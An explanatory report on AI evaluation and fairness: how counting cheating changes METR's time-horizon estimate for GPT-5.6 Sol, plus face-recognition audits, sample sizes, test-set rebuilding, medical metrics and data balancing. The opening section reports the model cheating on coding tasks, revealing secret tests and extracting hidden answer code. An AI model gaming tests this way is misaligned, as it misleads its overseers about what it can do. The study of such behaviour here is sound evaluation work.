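How a test scores rule-breaking can change the result even more than how it scores guesses. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time a person would need, and the model may take much less.

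METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests its program had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

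| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The model and its attempts were the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure fits a designer who wants to know how often the model does the job as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no loophole. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

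METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It says the amount of cheating probably depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

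## Revising test cohorts and measures

Developers can change how they test a system without changing how they train it, and outsiders can test a product without seeing its training data. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, began the closest thing to a trial of whether better testing leads to better systems.

### The repeat audit

Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on a set of portraits in May 2017, sent the companies the results that December and named them publicly in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' newer programs in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates.

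| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All portraits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about six months. Error rates fell for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

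Publicity probably sped up the named companies' improvement. If general progress in the industry explained it, Amazon and Kairos would presumably have improved too, but in 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were still similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This comparison is weaker than a controlled trial, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on the portraits in 2017 and the named companies were not chosen at random.

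A company could also have improved its score by fitting its program to this one test. The researchers had not released the portraits, but the *Gender Shades* paper explained how to assemble a similar collection, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against 17.0% in the repeat audit. Much of the difference arose because IBM counted only answers that its program gave with at least 99% confidence. The audit made a smaller omission of the same kind by leaving out portraits in which a program found no face. Either rule can make a program look more accurate than it is if it gives no answer on difficult faces, so a test should also report how many faces in each group received no answer.

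For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) used different pictures, with 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities. They chose 20 celebrities from each combination of sex and darker or lighter skin. In October 2019 they tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups on which each program did best and worst.

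| Company | Guessing sex | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft's improvement carried over to new faces, so its program had not merely learned the parliamentary portraits. The sex of celebrities may be easier to guess than that of strangers, because all three companies also sold software that names celebrities and so already had pictures of many of them. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the small gaps, though, since Clarifai's software named 95% of the celebrities correctly but still had a 19-point gap in guessing sex.

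Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the audited task. The age results fit this but are poor evidence for it. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they may already have shrunk. The researchers also calculated each person's age from the photograph's upload date, which may be years after it was taken. Clarifai, which had not been audited, had the smallest age gap. The evidence supports a real improvement in guessing sex, on more than one collection of faces, but leaves open whether anything else improved.

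### Choosing the people and the pictures

Designers revising a test cohort first decide which groups and combinations of groups to count. For its test of Cognitec's police software, the National Physical Laboratory chose Asian, Black and white people because they are the largest ethnic groups in both the national population and the arrest records. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Counting sex and ethnicity only separately would not have shown that Black women were the most affected.

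The rate also differed greatly by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people aged 42 or over. Combining age with sex and ethnicity would have divided the cohort into 24 groups averaging about 16 people each. Designers can't fill every combination, so they should choose the important ones before recruiting. They should at least keep the ages similar across ethnic groups, because otherwise a comparison by ethnicity is partly a comparison by age.

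The test pictures should match those the system will process in use. The laboratory's pictures varied in lighting and background, but the photographers retook any that were out of focus, and the researchers resized the pictures so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. These choices are sensible for a test of pictures that an officer takes on the street. For stills from security cameras, designers would do better to keep the blurred pictures and add small, badly lit faces filmed from above.

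Designers can recruit equal numbers from each group, which gives a usable error rate for each, and then weight those rates to calculate the overall rate for any population. The laboratory did this at a threshold of 0.7. Searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody 34% of the time with equal groups, 15% with the census mix and 13% with the mix of people police arrest. A police force needs the last figure to estimate how many false leads to expect, but that figure alone would hide the much higher rate for Black women.

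### How many people are enough

Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An error rate above this bound would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

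At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software had no false positives in 3,914 searches, which gives an upper bound on the false positive rate of 3/3,914, or 0.08%. But the searches used pictures of only 401 people. If a woman resembles someone else in the database, several of her pictures may match that person, so ten pictures of her are not ten independent trials. Counting people instead of searches gives a bound of 3/401, or 0.75%, almost ten times as high.

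The laboratory's results at the lower threshold of 0.8 help to locate the right bound between these two. The rate of 9.9% for Black women had a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 60 women supplied roughly 590 searches, which would have given a standard error of only 1.2 points if they had been independent. About 130 independent searches, or little more than two per woman, would give a standard error of 2.6 points. By the same calculation, the 3,914 searches for the whole cohort were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, which would put the bound near 0.3%. However, false positives may cluster differently at a threshold of 0.9, so 0.75% is the safer figure to quote.

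The bounds for single groups are much looser. With 60 Black women as the independent units, finding no false positives at 0.9 gives a bound of 5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% for each of the six combinations of sex and ethnicity would take 3,000 people per group, or 18,000 in all. Few organisations can recruit that many. NIST reaches such numbers by using millions of existing police and immigration photographs, but it has less control over how the pictures were taken.

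The celebrity test was smaller still. Microsoft's program guessed the wrong sex in one of 400 pictures of darker-skinned women, but the pictures showed only 20 different women. A program that gets 14% of such people wrong could still get all 20 right.

### Reporting and selecting by group

Small groups also make it hard to tell which group a system performs worst on. If a test has 20 groups of 50 people and the system's true error rate is 10% for every group, chance alone will typically produce a measured error rate of about 18% in the worst group. A disaggregated evaluation that reports only that result will suggest a large disparity where none exists, so it should report every group's error rate with a margin of error.

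Testing many groups also produces false findings. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledged this problem but judged that its evaluation needed no correction. Its report has twelve main comparisons, and the simplest correction divides the 5% limit by twelve, to about 0.4%. The differences by ethnicity, and between Black men and Black women in false positives, are still significant at that level, but the difference in false positives between women and men (p = 0.025) is not. A stricter limit also makes a test more likely to miss a real difference.

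The laboratory's 2025 report treats a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. This is a poor criterion because systems pass more easily when the cohort is smaller. If the laboratory tested Corsight's software on the same 51 Black men and 86 white men as Cognitec's, the eight-point gap between the two groups' true positive rates has a 95% interval of about −2 to 18 percentage points. The laboratory would need around 220 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points. It would be better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass a system only if the whole interval lies below it, so that a test with too few people would not clear the system.

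Once results for each group exist, a team can choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy instead of the highest average. With this rule, chance results in the smallest groups can decide the choice. Suppose ten candidate models are each right 80% of the time for a group of 25 people, and their errors are unrelated. The standard error of each model's score is eight points, so the luckiest model will typically score about 92%. The team will then choose a model that is no better than the others for this group and overestimate its accuracy. Testing the chosen model on new people gives a better estimate, but making the choice itself more reliable requires comparing the models on a larger group. The rule also considers only the worst group's accuracy, so the chosen model may do much worse than another candidate in other groups. A team can avoid large losses there by setting a minimum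 accuracy for every group and choosing the model with the best average among those that meet it.

Revised test cohorts cannot help a group that nobody has recorded. Raji and colleagues took the celebrities' ethnicity from fan websites and judged skin type partly by eye, which would not work for ordinary people. Collecting better records can intrude on privacy. For example, IBM built a collection of varied faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. The usual categories may also omit some groups. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers whom a face check locked out of their accounts, a failure that a test comparing only men and women would not find. The search for subsets by Salaudeen and colleagues does not require such records, but somebody still has to work out what the selected examples have in common.

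A balanced cohort can also miss a fault in the set of answers a system can give. Of the 10,000 celebrities Clarifai's software could name, 74% were white. The test had equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned celebrities, so its accuracy figures could not reveal this imbalance. The researchers found it by examining the list of names.

Practice in 2026 is uneven. NIST reports false matches by region, sex and age, but Metzger and colleagues found that few of the speech developers' evaluations they reviewed considered accents.

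### Rebuilding a test set

Even a good test may become less reliable when researchers use it for years to choose between models, because they may end up choosing models that suit its particular pictures. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from Flickr that users had uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Online workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a named object. The researchers then matched the 10,000 new pictures to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who selected a picture.

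Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With so many pictures, chance could account for only about one point of the drop. The researchers divided the rest between two possible causes: the models' adaptation to the old test pictures and differences between the old and new pictures.

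The models' results are evidence against adaptation as the main cause. Their ranking hardly changed between the old and new tests, and each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If recent progress had come from fitting the old test, the later models should have gained little on the new one. Recht and colleagues admit that adaptation could still have lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

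The researchers also made two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of pictures, using different rules for which pictures to keep. They checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
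| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule for choosing pictures changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is as large as the range in accuracy across almost all the neural networks in the study. An accuracy of 80% on ImageNet means little unless we know how people chose the pictures.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop on the matched set to the matching itself. The paper compares this to matching coins by their records. Suppose one pile of coins always lands heads, another pile is fair, and each coin is tossed ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. If those fair coins are picked to match the trick ones, the two sets will have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time in future.

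Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each picture, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. Flickr's pictures were generally harder to recognise than ImageNet's. A Flickr picture with a score of 0.75 was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same score. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculate that the share of the new set that still resembles the unfiltered Flickr pictures is

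$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

where n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary across the Flickr pictures. With both set to 2, as in one of their illustrations, the share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

The researchers then had forty new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the two sets were supposed to match. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The same bias can affect a medical test cohort. If a team matches new patients to old ones by a single blood-pressure reading, and the new patients come from a healthier population, the two groups will differ in true blood pressure. The team can detect this by measuring everyone again after selection.

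A rebuilt test set can show whether models have merely adapted to the old one. It does little to make the data more representative, because a team that uses the original method will also reproduce the same gaps in coverage.

### Matching the measure to the task

Medical imaging has the most detailed guidance on choosing a performance measure. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) sets out recommendations that a large international group of experts agreed on through several rounds of consultation. The guidance covers systems that classify a whole image, find objects in it, or mark which pixels belong to a structure, either for all objects together or for each one separately.

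The user first decides which of these tasks fits the medical purpose, then describes the problem in a "problem fingerprint", a structured list of properties that affect the choice of measure. These include whether the boundary, volume or centre of a structure matters most, how small the structures are, how rare each class is, and whether finding nothing could be the correct result. The user then follows a decision tree to a set of suitable measures, with warnings about mistakes in applying them.

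The mistakes can be large, as invented examples with the Dice coefficient show. This common measure compares the set of pixels A that a system marks with the set B that an expert marks:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice coefficient measures overlap on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a brain scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and four of 10 pixels each. A system that marks the large one perfectly and misses the others has a Dice coefficient of 0.98, although it has found one tumour in five. If the doctor needs to find every tumour, the task is object detection, and a measure of overlap is the wrong choice.

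The Dice coefficient can also heavily penalize trivial errors on small structures. If a system marks a square of 20 by 20 pixels one column too far to the right, the coefficient is 0.95. The same error on a square of 2 by 2 pixels gives 0.5. A team that averages these scores may prefer a model that does slightly better on tiny structures, even if a shift of one pixel has no medical importance.

Maier-Hein and colleagues also warn against ignoring how the data are grouped, for example when patients have different numbers of images. A system might correctly classify 95% of one patient's 80 images but only 60% of the five images from each of four other patients. Its accuracy would then be 88% averaged over images but 67% averaged over patients. The second figure is the better guide to how the system will do for the next patient. The same problem arises when one hospital supplies most of the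 scans.

The guidance is based on expert agreement and worked examples. These show that people can apply it to many medical tasks, but not that systems chosen with it help patients more than other systems. It also largely assumes that the reference answers are correct, so a carefully chosen measure will not reveal that a label records cost instead of health.

### From finding a fault to fixing it

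A better test can help a buyer or developer choose the best system available, but it does not change a system already trained. If every candidate learned from X-rays in which the hospital indicates the diagnosis, worst-group accuracy may identify the model that relies on the hospital least, but that model may still be unsafe. Obermeyer and colleagues used a better test to expose the fault in the care-management algorithm, but they needed a new label to reduce it.

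The companies in the repeat audit also had to produce new versions of their programs. IBM and Microsoft implied that more varied training data had played an important part, but neither published enough detail to separate the effect of the data from the effects of other changes. IBM's new version still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six.

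## Collecting, balancing and reweighting training data

A team whose system does badly on one group of people can collect more examples of that group, or give more weight in training to the examples it already has. Whether either helps depends on why the system makes more errors on that group, and a shortage of examples is only one possible reason.

### What more examples can fix

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Suppose a team trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and records the models' most common answer for each person.

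Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the information available. If two people have identical census records and only one of them earns more than $50,000, any rule will be wrong about one of them. Bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice here, is the extra error that arises when the models' usual answer differs from the best possible one, for example because the team has fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. Variance is the extra error that arises because single models depart from the usual answer, depending on the sample they learned from. The error for group g is then

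$$\text{err}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

and the gap between two groups is

$$\big|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|$$

With yes-or-no answers, variance counts as negative where the model's usual answer is not the best one, because the other answer is then better. Each part has its own remedy, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | Remedy |
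|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4% | 6% | 2 | More informative features |
| Bias | 1% | 3% | 2 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 9% | 7 | More examples |
| Total | 7% | 18% | 11 | |

Unlimited examples of both groups would remove the variance but leave a gap of 4 points.

A team can't observe the three parts directly, but it can estimate how much of a gap more data would remove. It trains the model on samples of increasing size n, measures each group's error, and fits the curve $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

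Chen and colleagues fitted such curves to Adult, the income dataset that Ceccon and colleagues also used. Chen's model missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men who earned over $50,000. The gap in missed cases shrank by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, and the curves predict a gap of about 4 points with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 11% for men and 3% for women, and the curves predict that more data would not shrink this 8-point gap.

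To find which features might help, the researchers looked for groups in which the model's error rates differed most between men and women. Among executives and managers, it failed to identify 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other jobs, the figures were 54% and 46%. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

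Chen and colleagues also used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the total, while white patients made up 71%. A group's size in the data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform for that group.

The method assumes that the labels are right. If the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had learned from unlimited records of Black patients, it would have predicted their costs with almost no variance and still ranked them too low.

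### Dividing a fixed number of examples

A team that can afford only a certain number of examples has to decide how many to take from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group g as

$$r_g = \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is error that anybody's examples can reduce, and $\delta_g$ is what remains. Suppose the team wants the lowest average error in a population where group g has share $\gamma_g$. It should move examples from one group to another until one more example would lower the average by the same amount in every group. The best share of the training data for group g is then

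$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

If 90% of a population is in group A and 10% is in group B, σ² is the same for both groups, and p = 1, then group B's best share of the training set is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%. The table shows the first term of the error for 10,000 training examples and σ² = 50.

| Examples from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error in the population |
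|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 (proportional) | 0.56% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 7,500 and 2,500 (best average) | 0.67% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 (equal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The proportional and equal samples give the same average error, and a sample between them gives a lower one. So even a team that cares only about average error has a reason to over-sample a small group, because the first few thousand examples of any group reduce error the most. If group B were harder to learn, with a σ² four times as large, its best share of the sample would rise to 40%.

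Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five real datasets, letting the exponents vary by group. For animals in a set of small photographs, the exponent p was 0.47, so doubling the number of animal photographs would reduce the first term by 28%. For women in the Adult dataset, p was 0.018, and doubling their number would reduce the term by about 1%. The researchers caution against reading much into single estimates, since quite different values can fit the same results.

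They also tested whether a small first sample could guide later collection. They used 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books to estimate which mix would give the lowest error for the worse-off genre when predicting readers' ratings. On average, this mix did better for the worse-off genre than a proportional or an equal sample. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. One pilot sample of this size can show that a group needs more examples, but it is too unreliable for setting an exact quota.

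### Balancing the examples already available

If a misleading cue causes the errors, new examples may not be necessary. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) notes that correcting the model can then help a small group without further examples of it, which is not true of distribution shift in general. Researchers have compared several such corrections on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird, and on similar datasets.

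**Subsampling** randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so subsampling keeps 56 images from each of the four groups and discards 95% of the data. In the images that remain, the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

**Reweighting** keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often, so that each group appears equally often during training. A variant that needs no group labels balances classes instead, such as waterbirds and landbirds. Just Train Twice, which also needs no group labels, first trains a network briefly and records the examples it misclassifies, which should include many where the cue is wrong. It then trains a second network on data in which each of those examples is repeated many times.

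**Group distributionally robust optimisation**, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} J(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The method gives every group a weight. At each step it measures each group's loss, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total loss. A group's weight falls again as the network improves on it.

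Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They used Waterbirds, CelebA's hair colours, and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, and the misleading cue is words such as "never". The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the misleading cue is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

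| Method | Group labels in the training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
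| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better than the other methods only on MultiNLI. Subsampling did almost as well on the other three datasets and took about an eighth of the time per pass through the data. It also stayed accurate in long training runs, while reweighting became less accurate. Once a large network has memorised the few exceptions, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight changes little.

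On CelebA, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, but Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with the same loss. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method, and kept the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Much of the apparent benefit of a special training method can therefore come from selecting models by a better measure. Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data, so every method in the table needs them, including those that don't use them in training.

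Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data" because subsampling succeeded in their experiments. But all four of their datasets contain a strong link between a cue and the label, and most of the discarded examples reinforce it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another condition under which less data is better. The examples nearest a max-margin classifier's boundary determine where it lies. The paper proves that if extreme examples are fairly common, a large group will contain more of them than a small one and will push the boundary towards the small group. Cutting all groups to the same size restores the balance. Without a strong cue or such extremes, a team that discards 95% of its data will mostly increase the variance.

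Reweighting also increases variance, because it makes training depend heavily on the few examples of a rare group. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was very rare in the training data, but helped less than a better mix of examples would have. Reweighting the book reviews made the predictions worse.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer computes weighted sums of the features from earlier layers and uses them to produce an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) suspected that networks trained on Waterbirds learn what the birds look like, but that the last layer puts too much weight on the background. They tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy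 of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%.

One method trains the whole network in the ordinary way, discards the last layer, and fits a new one to a small set of images in which every group is the same size. It repeats the fitting ten times with different random subsets and averages the weights. Only the small set needs group labels.

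| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the cue is useful for most examples in data like these. On Waterbirds, the new last layer did as well as ordinary training on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues built a training set in which both kinds of bird appeared equally often on land and on water, and ordinary training on it reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group.

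Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. The Waterbirds networks were first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their success does not show that a network trained from scratch would have such features. Kirichenko and colleagues found useful features in networks trained from scratch on an artificial task with pairs of digits, but not when the cue matched the label perfectly in training and was much easier to learn than the reliable feature. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues raised the share of answers based on shape from 21% to 34%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

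Retraining only the last layer has other limits. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and that a new classifier with access to all the layers has higher worst-group accuracy. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applies the method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a coloured patch beside the lesion. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one dropped significantly. A clinic might accept that trade-off, but it suggests that retraining partly moved errors from malignant lesions to benign ones.

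### When a group's share makes no difference

Balancing sometimes has no effect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layers of networks that had already learned from part of a dataset. They used new sets of examples, all the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, the network did equally well on older patients whether the new set contained only older patients or none. On photographs of skin lesions, however, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the new set contained no images from that source.

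A group's sensitivity to the mix was not consistently related to how rare it had been in the earlier training data, how badly the network did on it at first, or how unevenly its labels were distributed, so these usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. For instance, X-rays showing medical devices made up less than 20% of the earlier data, but including more of them did not help.

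The researchers propose that the mix matters when the network represents the groups differently. They compare the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer for two groups with the same label, such as men and women who both have fluid around the lungs. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of numbers have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each label, then for two last layers trained on different mixes, the accuracy on any group a satisfies

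$$|\text{acc}'_a - \text{acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{acc}' - \text{acc}''|$$

With ε = 0.02 and the same overall accuracy, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, because the last layer's outputs can't differ much between two groups if its inputs are nearly the same for both.

In a simple test, a network had to classify red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. Changing the share of red digits in the new set did not affect accuracy on red digits, but changing the share of digits below five greatly affected accuracy on those digits. This is because a network has to represent which digit it sees but can ignore the colour. On the real datasets, groups that were further apart were also more sensitive to the mix. With two large radiology networks, balancing the kind of X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy on those groups by two or three points,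 while balancing sex or ethnicity hardly changed it.

This seems to conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that networks did worse on women when the training X-rays were mostly of men. Alloula and colleagues cite two other medical studies, by Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025), in which training on more images of women did not improve results for women and sometimes made results worse. The design of the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. In the main experiments of Alloula and colleagues, the network had already been trained on any group that was missing from the new set. When they trained whole networks, the mix of groups had up to ten times as large an effect. Larrazabal and colleagues also tested 14 diseases, and differences between the sexes may matter for only some of them.

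The distance could help a hospital decide which images to pay for, but a small distance is a weak reason to stop collecting images from a minority. The groups were coarse, such as white and non-white patients, and a network insensitive to that division may still do badly on a particular ethnic group within one of them. The researchers also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity by training a network to bring the groups' numbers closer together. The change in accuracy across the range of mixes fell from about 0.01 to 0.00, but the original change was too small for this result to prove much.

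### Added and balanced data that failed

More training data can make a system worse if it brings a new cue. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on combinations of four public collections of chest X-rays to recognise nine conditions. In 43% of cases, a network trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than a network trained on data from one, even though adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data. Because disease rates differed between the hospitals, the network could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, as in the experiments of Zech and colleagues. Equalising the rates helped in some cases but not all.

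Training a face-recognition system on equal numbers of faces from each group does not guarantee equal error rates. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained networks on different mixes of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces (the dataset's own categories). Training on African faces alone, or on mixes with extra African faces, gave more even results than training on a balanced set. The formula of Rolf and colleagues allows for this, because groups with different values of σ² need different numbers of examples to reach the same error. Even results can still be inaccurate, so a developer would also have to check that no group had become worse off. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that using more photographs of the same people, instead of photographs of new people, could improve accuracy for every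 group, a difference that a count of faces per group would not show.

A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested neural networks on X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, including six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. Methods such as resampling reduced the performance gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the networks with the smallest gaps on that data often did not have the smallest gaps on data from other sources. Networks that encoded less information about patients' age, sex or race tended to have smaller gaps on the new data. A hospital that buys a "fair" system therefore has to measure the gaps again on its own patients.

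*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the data are balanced and correctly labelled. A company wants to predict job applicants' ability from their résumé scores. Half the applicants belong to group A, whose ability averages 1, and half to group B, whose ability averages −1. Within each group, ability has a variance of 1. The résumé score equals ability plus random noise, also with a variance of 1, and the company does not know which group an applicant belongs to.

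The straight line with the smallest mean squared error predicts that ability is two thirds of the score. Applicants in group A have an average score of 1, so the line predicts 0.67 for them on average, which is 0.33 too low. It predicts −0.67 for group B, which is 0.33 too high. The gap of 0.67 between the two groups' errors remains even with unlimited data. The best curve predicts slightly better than any straight line here, but still leaves a gap of about 0.65.

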